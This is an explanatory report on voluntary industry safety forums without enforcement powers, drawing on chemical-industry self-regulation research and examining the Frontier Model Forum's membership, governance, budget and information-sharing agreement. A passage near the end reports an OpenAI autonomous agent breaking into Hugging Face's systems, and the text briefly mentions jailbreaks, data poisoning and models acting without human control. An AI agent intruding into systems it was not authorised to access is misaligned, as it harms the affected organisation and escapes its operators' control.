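# Voluntary industry safety forums without enforcement powers: why companies join, what the forums disclose, and how they compare with binding rules

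## What is a voluntary safety forum, and what powers does it lack?

A voluntary safety forum is an association that companies can freely join or leave, and through which they agree on safety practices or share safety information. Companies in the chemical, nuclear, financial and internet industries have set up bodies to deal with shared dangers, some with real power over their members and many with almost none. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. Its members are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

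These associations lack enforcement power, meaning the power to find that a member broke a rule and impose a penalty such as a fine, expulsion or the loss of a licence. Even if a forum's guidance is excellent, a member that ignores it will probably face nothing worse than complaints from its peers.

Much of the theory comes from research on pollution. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, defines self-regulation as providing public goods beyond what the law requires, and industry self-regulation as firms joining together to control their collective behaviour. This definition does not cover how firms are held to their commitments. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a classification of twenty technical ways to govern AI models once they are in use, writes that under industry self-regulation companies set the standards themselves, and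 reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies take the place of government action. Ansari calls the result "a floor that binds only the signatories".

### Five steps from pledge to regulator

Industry bodies differ in how much they can do to a member, and a scale with five steps covers most of them.

1. A joint pledge. Companies sign a common promise and create no organisation to look after it. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.
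2. A forum that shares information and publishes guidance. The Frontier Model Forum belongs here.
3. A forum with outside certification, whose members must let an independent body check them against a standard. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, began with self-monitoring and reached this step in the 2000s, when its trade association started to require certificates from outside auditors.
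4. A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and can punish them, usually under a government's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American brokers on these terms.
5. A statutory regulator, which draws its powers from law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recall a medical device, order changes to its label or withdraw its authorisation, powers that Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, sets against the voluntary promises of AI companies.

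Real bodies can fit more than one of these steps. The Accord is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, as members of a forum do. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met US officials on 3 December and accepted target dates, including the end of 2026 for hiring the auditor. If all this happens, the pledge will become something close to a certified forum, though each company will hire its own auditor.

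The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a planned body modeled on FINRA, while The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are going ahead without government oversight.

Ansari's definition of "self-regulation" excludes any independent certification institution. Ansari therefore rates three of the twenty mechanisms as impossible under self-regulation, because each needs a trusted outsider to verify it: secure hardware that attests to what a model ran, cryptographic proofs of a model's computations, and hardware-backed certificates for computing jobs. Ansari acknowledges that these ratings follow from the definition, and that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors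 could score better.

Five months earlier, Ansari had defined the boundary of industry self-regulation differently. The companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), lists the growing role of third-party evaluators and auditors among its examples related to industry self-regulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies the term even more broadly, to the technical standards and codes of practice that companies help write under the European Union's AI Act, a binding law with public enforcement. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the Accord, including its use of external assessors, as "effectively still industry self-regulation".

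A more useful test is who hires the certifier and what happens if the certifier refuses approval. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations of AI models usually take place because the developer opted in or commissioned and paid for them. Either way, the developer controls the terms, so the evaluation is still part of a voluntary system. An outside check is no longer voluntary when a company cannot lawfully sell its product without passing it.

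American state laws provide for both voluntary and mandatory outside checks on AI developers. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets expert bodies earn an official designation as independent verification organisations, but does not require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, although the auditors might do the same work in both states.

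### The missing powers

An information-sharing forum lacks five powers that regulators commonly hold, though people often assume that a body with "safety" in its mission has at least some of them.

A voluntary safety forum cannot compel its members to share information. Members share only what they have agreed to share, and a member that regrets the agreement can leave. Banks, by contrast, must report suspicious transactions, which is one reason Ansari treats money-laundering controls as a model for monitoring the use of AI.

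A voluntary forum also cannot inspect its members. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, count centrifuges and take measurements under treaties. Outside evaluators of AI models have no comparable right of entry. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limited evaluators' access to details of the models and demanded results on very short deadlines.

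A voluntary forum cannot publish over a member's objection, or at least cannot keep doing so for long. Representatives of the member companies make up the Frontier Model Forum's operating board, so the companies that a critical report would embarrass also govern the organisation that would issue it. By contrast, the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events involving medical devices, and no manufacturer sits on a board that could close the database.

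Lenox gives two reasons why these forums cannot fine their members. Competition authorities are suspicious of associations of rivals that impose fines, since a cartel would do much the same, and a firm that dislikes its punishment can quit. Expulsion is similarly weak because a company can stay in business after losing its membership. Responsible Care expelled no members for non-compliance in its first decade.

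AI companies already face the competition problem. According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said companies would need a narrow government waiver before they could discuss slowing down together. The Center suggests that the Accord's line about regular meetings could serve as that waiver, which would make it the most important line in the document. This is a conjecture about how the authorities will act, and a court may disagree.

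Last, a forum cannot force a company to change, delay or withdraw a model. Rost writes that no institution can compel a frontier developer to do so, which is true of forums but too strong a claim about governments. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the 2026 shutdown of the Fable 5 model as a demonstration that the US government can switch off the most powerful models overnight. Amodei has argued that such a power should be set out in law and given to a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation.

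Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: others can observe what an organisation does (information), a competent body can make it justify itself (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). A forum gives its members some information and perhaps some debate behind closed doors, but it cannot impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA's regime "strong" on accountability and the AI companies' voluntary commitments "failing".

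As Rost says, these are one analyst's ratings, and they concern company policies and joint pledges rather than a forum itself. They also rest on the observation that companies report on themselves without external verification. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and Kalkar and colleagues note that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. If the companies keep this promise, outsiders will have better information but still no means of imposing consequences.

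### Sharing, reporting and disclosure

Suppose a developer finds that a pattern of requests gets past its model's safeguards, and that someone has already used it to break into a company's network. The developer can warn other developers in confidence, which is information sharing. It can formally notify an authority or the public of the harmful event, which is incident reporting. Or it can make the safety-relevant facts public, which is disclosure. A public incident report is both incident reporting and disclosure, but a developer can do any one of the three without the others.

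Voluntary safety forums mostly help their members share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement of March 2025 under which member firms exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Little of this information need be made public, which is reasonable because a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw would also show attackers how to exploit it.

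Incident reporting usually needs legal backing. According to Rost, California's SB 53 created the first mandatory incident-reporting requirements for frontier models. Ansari recommends modelling such systems on aviation, which keeps reporting separate from legal liability and investigators separate from both the airlines and the regulator. Without that separation, Ansari warns, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

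Public disclosure puts pressure on companies by informing people outside the industry. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of AI incidents and company filings, cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, where investors and neighbours could see which mines were dangerous. Mine owners could have learned something about roof supports from a confidential exchange, but it would not have put that kind of pressure on them. Vague disclosure may not do so either. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but readers cannot learn about a particular failure from a general warning of that sort.

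*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish short summaries about the models they use internally and give fuller, confidential reports to evaluators or regulators. It justifies the confidentiality by citing risks to security, intellectual property and public relations. Security and intellectual property are familiar grounds for redaction, but the risk to public relations is the same pressure that made disclosure work on the mines.

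Private sharing also makes a forum difficult to judge from outside. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even where rival models could plausibly have the same weakness. Developers may share some reports privately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) nonetheless treats the lack of sharing as real, and recommends a dedicated centre for frontier AI like those other industries use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

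### Who has a seat

Some forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum, admit only companies. The Forum's *Our mission* says that fees from member firms fund the organization and that it does not lobby. Its mandate includes sharing information with governments, academics and civil society, but only the member firms govern the Forum.

Mixed forums also include members from outside industry. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, includes civil-society groups and academic institutions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with more independent leadership. Independent technical experts would hold a majority of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

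A seat on the board of a mixed forum gives outsiders none of the missing powers. An academic on the board, for example, cannot demand a company's test results or fine it for hiding them. Outsiders can read drafts, object before publication and, as a last resort, resign in public protest. Their presence probably makes companies slower to describe unrepaired flaws, since outsiders have no flaws of their own to protect. A company-only forum is therefore better suited to exchanging secrets, but it is a poor source of independent judgment about their significance.

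### Why governments and companies like forums, and why critics do not

The usual argument for voluntary forums is speed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. A forum can revise its guidance as soon as its members agree, without new legislation.

A forum also starts with people who have both the expertise and the access needed to evaluate models. Rost reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute has documented model capabilities that exceed its own evaluators' expertise. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers hold most of the data, logs and access that a serious evaluation needs.

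A national regulator has authority only over companies that operate or sell in its territory, whereas a forum can in principle admit a company from anywhere. In practice, this advantage may be modest. TechCentral notes that Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model regardless of origin but does not explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

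Ansari finds that voluntary coordination has an advantage over law in one task, getting companies to display their models' reasoning in a similar way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic offers several ways of displaying this reasoning, while OpenAI supplies only summaries. It would be hard to write one legal rule for such different products, but the companies could agree on a common approach. Of the twenty mechanisms, this is the only one Ansari rates as a primary lever under self-regulation. Ansari gives twelve others a supporting role, mostly because the companies already use them.

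A forum can let governments try out requirements before making them law. Hassabis proposes that developers submit models voluntarily at first, and that testing become compulsory for the US market once the method has been shown to work. The Accord also leaves room for later laws. Companies also hope that regulating themselves will make a stricter law less likely or shape what it contains.

Critics mainly suspect that companies make voluntary commitments to pre-empt regulation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) welcomes ethical principles from industry but objects that they bind nobody and are often too abstract to guide anyone. It repeats a warning about "ethics washing", the use of ethics talk to avoid regulation. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms,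 the French safety group CeSIA similarly complained that the pledge lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also states that an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind them.

These points are true by definition, but they do not settle whether a promise without penalties changes what companies do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises an economic objection: one careless developer could ruin the whole industry while bearing only part of the loss, so each has a strong incentive to cut corners. It also argues that the Frontier Model Forum is still very far from resembling the nuclear industry's own safety body. Lenox, writing with the chemical industry of the early 1990s in mind, reached a similar judgment about informal pressure, concluding that trade association programmes are only as effective as the explicit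 sanctions behind them.

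## Why do companies join a forum that cannot punish them?

Joining a voluntary safety forum takes money and staff time, so companies that join must expect something in return. Research, most of it about pollution, suggests four main motives. Companies want to protect a reputation they share with the rest of their industry, to get benefits that only members receive, to head off a law (pre-emption), or to help write the practices that a later law may adopt. Any of these motives can draw many companies into a forum, but it is harder to explain why they would then take the expensive measures they promised.

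### A reputation held in common

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured what people at different distances from its plants thought of it. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while people farther away judged Dow by what they thought of the chemical industry. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the programme of that name to this discovery. Dow's exemplary plants did little for its reputation, so it had to persuade its competitors to improve as well.

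Lenox explains why it often fails when a careful company publishes its own safety record instead. Outsiders can learn little from one company's figures without comparing them with its rivals' figures, and activists may even single out the company that published, since it is the only one they can scrutinise. The companies therefore share a reputation, which Lenox calls a "reputation commons". As with a shared fishery, everyone in the industry benefits from it and anyone can damage it.

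In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, measuring how far other chemical companies' share prices strayed from their expected course over the next five days. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and once Responsible Care began it was negligible. The models explain only 1 to 2% of the movement in share prices, but the pattern held up in several alternative tests.

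Responsible Care therefore seems to have calmed investors, but non-members shared the benefit. An accident at a member's plant did less harm to the whole industry than before, while members were no better protected than non-members when an accident happened elsewhere. Barnett and King suspect that the members achieved this by giving the public more information, including through thousands of plant tours. That could work without making any plant safer. King and Lenox warn more generally, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that while a fishermen's union has to protect the fish, a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public perception.

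The motive is much stronger in some industries than in others. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counts only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Most belonged to industries that the public distrusted and that sold mainly to other manufacturers. Drug makers had no plans for a code, although a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to side effects. Nash argues this is because patients experience the benefits of medicines themselves, whereas few people notice the chemicals in household products.

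The largest companies in an industry usually have the most to lose from damage to its reputation. King and Lenox argue that DuPont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that joining was worthwhile whatever its competitors did. Delmas and Keller (2005) credit this idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who pointed out that some firms will provide a public good regardless of what others do if they benefit enough from it.

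### Benefits for members only

Companies with less at stake need a reward that outsiders cannot share. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) explains voluntary programmes with the economic theory of club goods. A club good, such as a golf course, is something that many people can use at once but that its owner can restrict to those who have paid. In a voluntary programme, the club good is the programme's name. Only members may use it, and one member's use takes nothing from the others. Members earn the use of the name mainly by meeting the programme's obligations, which benefit the public, and only to a small extent by paying fees.

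The name has value because some customers, investors and regulators want to reward careful companies but cannot tell which ones they are. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs* (2013) points out that a company can go back on its own promises more easily than it can change a programme's rules. It treats two features of a programme as decisive, the strictness of its standards and the strength of its "swords", meaning audits, public disclosure and sanctions. Strict standards make the name more valuable but deter companies from joining. A large membership makes the name better known, but if everyone belongs, it no longer identifies the leaders. Van 't Veld and Kotchen's formal model, also titled *Green Clubs* (2010), treats the reputation benefit as subject to crowding, like an ordinary club's facilities, and the environmental benefit as subject to free riding.

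A forum without enforcement powers has a weak claim to this kind of reputation, and the reputation will lose its value if enough members ignore the standards. The forum can still offer other benefits, such as confidential warnings about threats, which members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange. These warnings are a club good whose value does not depend on what the public thinks of the forum.

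Regulators can also favour members. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised not to give preferential treatment to companies that joined its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, but according to research that Potoski and Prakash cite, inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for non-participants. Investors may not reward a company for joining, but may punish one that stays out after its rivals have joined. Managers can then find it hard to justify the expense, because the only benefit they can show is that the company avoided a penalty.

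After an accident, membership can also help a company in court, where it can argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. But Moffet and colleagues report that several Canadian chemical producers hesitated to sign the industry's statement of principles because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it to decide whether they had taken due care.

The best evidence from the chemical industry does not favour club theory. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data to examine why companies stayed in a voluntary programme, and found that a wish to keep a generally useful scheme alive explained the data better than a wish for benefits only members could have. Barnett and King's finding that members had no special protection also counts against club theory. Both studies cover only this industry, and companies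 could well have different reasons for joining a forum that exchanges valuable secrets.

### Heading off a law, or helping to write it

Potoski and Prakash cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, among others, for the view that companies use voluntary programmes to pre-empt regulation. If voters and officials believe that an industry is already dealing with a problem, they will press less hard for a law. In the 1980s, Canadian chemical producers watched regulations multiply in the United States and hoped that voluntary action would spare them the same. Potoski and Prakash accept that pre-emption is plausible but note that it cannot explain why environmental groups, often the industry's fiercest critics, set up their own voluntary programmes in forestry and fishing. They add that a programme founded to prevent a law may later become serious.

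How much companies offer depends on how seriously they take the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* models a regulator bargaining with a single polluter when legislation is possible. In the model, some voluntary agreement always leaves both better off, but the size of the pollution cut depends on the probability of legislation. When there are many companies, each would like the others to make the cuts. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, by Dawson and Segerson, models an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a target voluntarily. In this model, some companies still have reason to take part, and the industry as a whole prefers the arrangement to the tax, even though it does not cut pollution at the lowest possible cost.

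Companies may also join to shape a future law, though this motive has less formal theory behind it. Moffet and colleagues list both influencing and forestalling regulation among the main objectives of the Canadian programme. A company that has helped write a code has probably adapted its operations to it, so a law that copied the code would cost that company little and might cost its rivals a great deal. Lenox notes that leading companies can lobby for such a law, and that some competition experts suspect them of trying to force out cheaper rivals. In AI, Hassabis's proposal to make voluntary testing compulsory later would give developers a similar reason to join early.

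Taking part in the drafting also protects a company against later changes to the forum's standards. Potoski and Prakash observe that members who have spent money to meet a standard are exposed if the programme's sponsors later tighten it. Some bodies reassure members with voting rules. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, changes a standard only if three-quarters of all its voting members and two-thirds of those that took part in the drafting approve.

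### Six companies and one safety practice

An example with invented numbers shows why companies might join a forum and still do nothing. Each of the six companies in an industry can adopt a safety practice that costs it 10. The practice makes a damaging accident less likely, which is worth 3 to every company, including the adopter. The six companies together gain 18 from each adoption, but the adopter gets only 3 of that and ends up 7 worse off than if it had done nothing.

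| Other companies that adopt | Result for a company that adopts | Result for a company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 9 |
| All five | 8 | 15 |

If all six companies adopted, each would gain 8 instead of nothing. But whatever the others do, a company is 7 better off not adopting. Every company has this same incentive to free ride, so none adopts.

Now suppose the companies form a forum. Membership costs each company 2 and brings it 4 in benefits that only members get, so all six join. None of them adopts the safety practice, because members lose nothing by failing to adopt it. The forum can report that the whole industry belongs, even though the industry is as dangerous as before.

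Suppose the forum could fine members that do not adopt, and that it detects half of all breaches. A company saves 7 by not adopting, so the fine must exceed 14 for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. The fine would have to exceed 7 if the forum detected every breach, and 70 if it detected only one in ten.

But members can leave. A company that stays and adopts the practice gains 2 from membership and loses 7 on the practice, so it is 5 worse off than if it quit. A fine of 15 would therefore empty the forum. To keep members that obey, the forum would have to offer benefits worth more than 9, the combined cost of the fee and the practice. If its only penalty is expulsion and it still misses half of all breaches, the benefits must exceed 16, counting only one year, so a forum whose benefits are worth 4 has no penalty that would make members adopt the practice and stay.

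Companies can still free-ride when joining a forum would pre-empt a law. In a simple example, six companies face a law that would leave each of them 12 worse off, and legislators will drop it if at least four join the forum. The forum charges a fee of 2 and offers no members-only benefits. Once four have joined, a fifth has no reason to, because it escapes the law anyway and saves the fee. If only three have joined, the next company will join, because paying 2 avoids a loss of 12. Four companies may therefore join while the other two benefit without paying. It may also happen that none join, if each expects the others to stay out.

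Lenox describes the same reasoning in work by Segerson and Dawson, in which some companies stay in a scheme because they fear it will otherwise fail, as long as membership costs them less than the law would. This explains membership only for companies whose absence would make the forum fail. Even those companies only have to join, unless the legislators check whether they have adopted the practice.

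### Who joins, and what joining does to them

Some companies gain more from membership than others. Suppose that a company with a bad safety record gets 4 from the forum's good name, while a company with a good record, which needs the name less, gets only 1. If the fee is 2, only the company with the bad record joins. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme without checks tends to attract companies that need its good name more than they deserve it. King and Lenox compare the forum to a "smoke screen" that makes members look alike. They found that early members of Responsible Care tended to be large and well known, but also more polluting than other companies in the same lines of business.

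Poor performers have the most room to improve, as Potoski and Prakash point out, and a programme that attracts only companies with spotless records may change nothing. A forum full of poor performers is therefore not necessarily a failure, but it becomes a problem if they have no reason to improve after joining.

Membership may even make companies less careful. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the loss, and a forum creates it when its reputation protects members from blame. In the example, part of the 3 that an adopter gains from its own practice may be protection from public anger or lawsuits. If membership already provides that protection, the practice might be worth only 1 to the adopter. The company would then save 9 by not adopting, and if half of all breaches were detected, the fine would have to exceed 18 to outweigh that saving.

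Vague rules make it easy to join without changing much. The Responsible Care codes required companies to run programmes and set goals but let them choose their own level of performance. King and Lenox note that a company could have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. They found no sign that members cut their toxic emissions faster than non-members.

Lenox divides members into leaders, who do the work, and laggards, who use the leaders' reputation. Some companies outside the forum are free riders. Others, which Lenox calls loners, act carefully on their own and may stay out because the laggards would harm their reputation. Whether a company is a member therefore doesn't prove how careful it is.

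### What could take the place of a fine?

Some researchers believe that informal influences can replace formal penalties. King and Lenox set out this case before testing it: executives feel ashamed when their peers learn that they lag behind, codes change what managers regard as normal, and members learn better methods from each other. In the example, a substitute for a fine must make adopting more attractive by more than 7. If it works only when someone notices the breach, and someone notices half the time, it must be worth more than 14.

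Learning is an exception because it makes the practice cheaper. If members could teach each other to do it for less than 3, every company would adopt it for its own benefit. A forum could plausibly achieve this with cheap improvements, but it would struggle if the cost came mainly from delay or lost sales, which shared expertise does little to reduce.

Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation. Suppose the six companies face the same choice every year, and each adopts the practice as long as everyone did so the year before. A company that stops saves 7 immediately but loses 8 in every later year, because the others stop too. Continuing pays if the company values next year's money at more than about 47% of this year's, or 64% if the others notice only half of all breaches. Most established companies value next year's money more highly than that, but a company struggling to survive might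 not.

The threat may not be believable, because if one company stops, the other five still gain 5 each by carrying on without it. They would have to hurt themselves to punish it. Older communities found ways to punish only the offender. Lenox mentions lobstermen in New England who cut the traps of anyone who overfished, and medieval traders who refused to deal with cheats. Modern companies cannot destroy a rival's property, and competition law prevents them from organising a boycott.

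Peer pressure is legal and takes few resources. In 2000, Nash reports, the American chemical industry's association decided to rank its members from 1 to 191 on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. Such a ranking would make a company adopt the practice in the example only if avoiding the embarrassment were worth more than 7 to it. But membership is worth only 2 after the fee, so a company would leave rather than put up with more than 2 of embarrassment, unless leaving was itself embarrassing. Nash mentions that some chemical companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. Peer pressure among American nuclear operators is much harder to escape because a regulator backs it.

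Investors, insurers, customers and staff can penalise a company whether or not it belongs to a forum. An insurer could charge a company more than 7 extra for not adopting the practice. Large customers could refuse to buy from it, much as American carmakers require many of their suppliers to adopt an international environmental standard. Lenox adds that public hostility makes it harder to hire and keep good employees. No single group has to impose the whole penalty, since 3 in higher premiums, 3 in a lower share price and 2 in recruitment costs would together exceed 7.

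These groups must be able to tell which companies have adopted the practice. After Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public, according to a trade report that Barnett and King quote. If premiums rise equally for careful and careless companies, they give neither a reason to change. King and Lenox conclude that a forum may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge its members. King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions, and they doubt that anyone could do similar research in many other industries.

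A threat of law can also replace a fine if it depends on what companies do, not merely on whether they join. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a summary of Andrew King's research, says that effective programmes use the power of outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. In the example, the law would cost each company 12. A company will adopt the practice to avoid the law only if refusing would raise the chance of the law by more than 58 percentage points, since 58% of 12 is about 7. One company among six will rarely have that much influence. If refusing raised the chance by only 10 points, the law would have to cost the company more than 70.

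The companies might do better to ask for a law. If it required only this practice and cost little to administer, each company would end up with 8 instead of nothing. A company that had already adopted the practice alone would gain the most, going from a loss of 7 to a gain of 8. Each of its five competitors had already been getting 3 from its efforts and would gain only 5 more.

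## How does the Frontier Model Forum work, and what does it give its members?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Publications* page, which lists its output and news up to July 2026, records no other company joining and none leaving.

### Who belongs, and who stays outside

The Forum's members do not include Elon Musk's xAI, Nvidia, the French developer Mistral, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu. In July 2026 TechCentral called xAI the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum, which is true only if China is left out, and TechCentral itself reported that DeepSeek and Zhipu were closing in on the frontier. Two of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, xAI and Nvidia, are outside the Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign the Accord.

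The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the requirements for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also promise to take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

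To join, a company must also have a process for reviewing the safety of its models that can delay or suspend a release, which could cost it money. But the applicant only has to show that a review "may" lead to a delay, so a company could qualify without ever having delayed a release.

The capability test is also easier to pass than it sounds. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders could pass. The best Chinese developers, which are not members, would therefore probably pass, but the members' accusations of copying, described below, make an invitation unlikely. The test gets harder each year as newer models reach 12 months of wide use, so a member could eventually fall below it. The Forum does not explain what would happen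 then.

The Forum also does not explain what would happen to a careless member. Its published criteria cover admission and do not require members to prove their safety record again later. Its public pages mention no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The bylaws may contain one, since trade associations often have such a rule, but a rule that outsiders don't know about can do little to reassure them.

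### The board and the budget

The Forum is registered as a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organizations exist to serve the common interests of their members, whereas a charity has to serve the public. American law requires the Forum to make its tax returns public, and the website Siviq reproduces the first one, for July 2023 to June 2024. According to the return, each voting member can appoint one director, and directors spent an average of one hour a week on Forum work.

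By December 2025 the board had six directors, one from each member. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), they included Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Most of the six worked in policy or public affairs. People in these jobs can speak for their companies and know what regulators want, but they probably rely on colleagues to judge whether a safety test is good.

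The founders also planned to hear from outsiders, and in the Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement, *Our purpose*, they promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy. The Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the board of company representatives. Outside experts attend some working groups, including one on biological risks that meets every two months, but they have no formal part in governing the Forum.

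Membership is cheap for companies of this size. The Forum collected $2 million in dues in its first year, when it had four members for most of it, and its annual report lists revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, when it had six. Both totals would fit equal dues of $500,000 a year. The first tax return also shows $500,000 still owed to the Forum in June 2024, which could be one member's unpaid dues. If dues are $500,000 a year, the three-year minimum commits a company to $1.5 million, plus staff time. A careless company could easily afford that, so outsiders can learn little about how careful a member is from its willingness to pay.

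The Forum spent about half of what it collected in its first year, including $202,278 on legal fees, a fifth of all spending, and $165,105 on advertising. The organisation was tiny. It hired an executive director in October 2023 and its first employee the following March. In the two years that the annual report covers, it spent 55 to 61% of its spending total on programmes.

The Forum does not lobby, but it answers government requests for comment, including one about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and it testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. American lobbying law generally exempts both activities. Still, they let the six companies present a shared technical view to officials who may later regulate them. This is one of the motives for joining that researchers found in the chemical industry.

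### The agreement of March 2025

Because competitors need legal protection before they can exchange secrets, the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' technical experts and lawyers what they could share and what protections they needed. It also practised on material that members had already published. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, and when OpenAI reported on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. All six members then signed an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

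The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data from which a model learns.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the methods of a group of attackers, or technical traces by which other companies could recognise them.
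- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities with which a model could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Companies have more reason to withhold some of these categories of information than others. Warning other members about attackers does a company little harm, since the same attackers threaten them all. Reporting a jailbreak is more awkward because the company admits that its own safeguards failed, although the recipients may well have the same weakness and be glad of the warning. Capabilities of concern are the hardest to share, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would have to tell its closest competitors what the model can do, and might prompt them to ask why the developer still plans to release it. Members probably share a good deal about threats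 and much less about capabilities.

The Forum describes the agreement as enabling its members to exchange information, so a company that finds a flaw apparently may report it but does not have to. The announcement includes no deadline for a warning and no requirement that a recipient act on it.

Only member firms may receive the information. The Forum's mandate mentions governments, academics and civil society, but the agreement leaves them out "at this stage". The announcement also describes the exchange as narrowly scoped and meant to manage major risks to national security and public safety.

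In July 2026, an autonomous agent built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that was not a member of the Forum. Hugging Face therefore had no claim to any warnings that members might have exchanged about such agents. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that Hugging Face found its investigation hindered by the guardrails on leading American models. It instead used a freely downloadable Chinese model to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

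Days later, Nvidia and 36 other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools. Its approach is nearly the opposite of the Forum's, since anyone can use an open-source tool. Microsoft belongs to both groups, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the Alliance's founders.

### What the first year achieved

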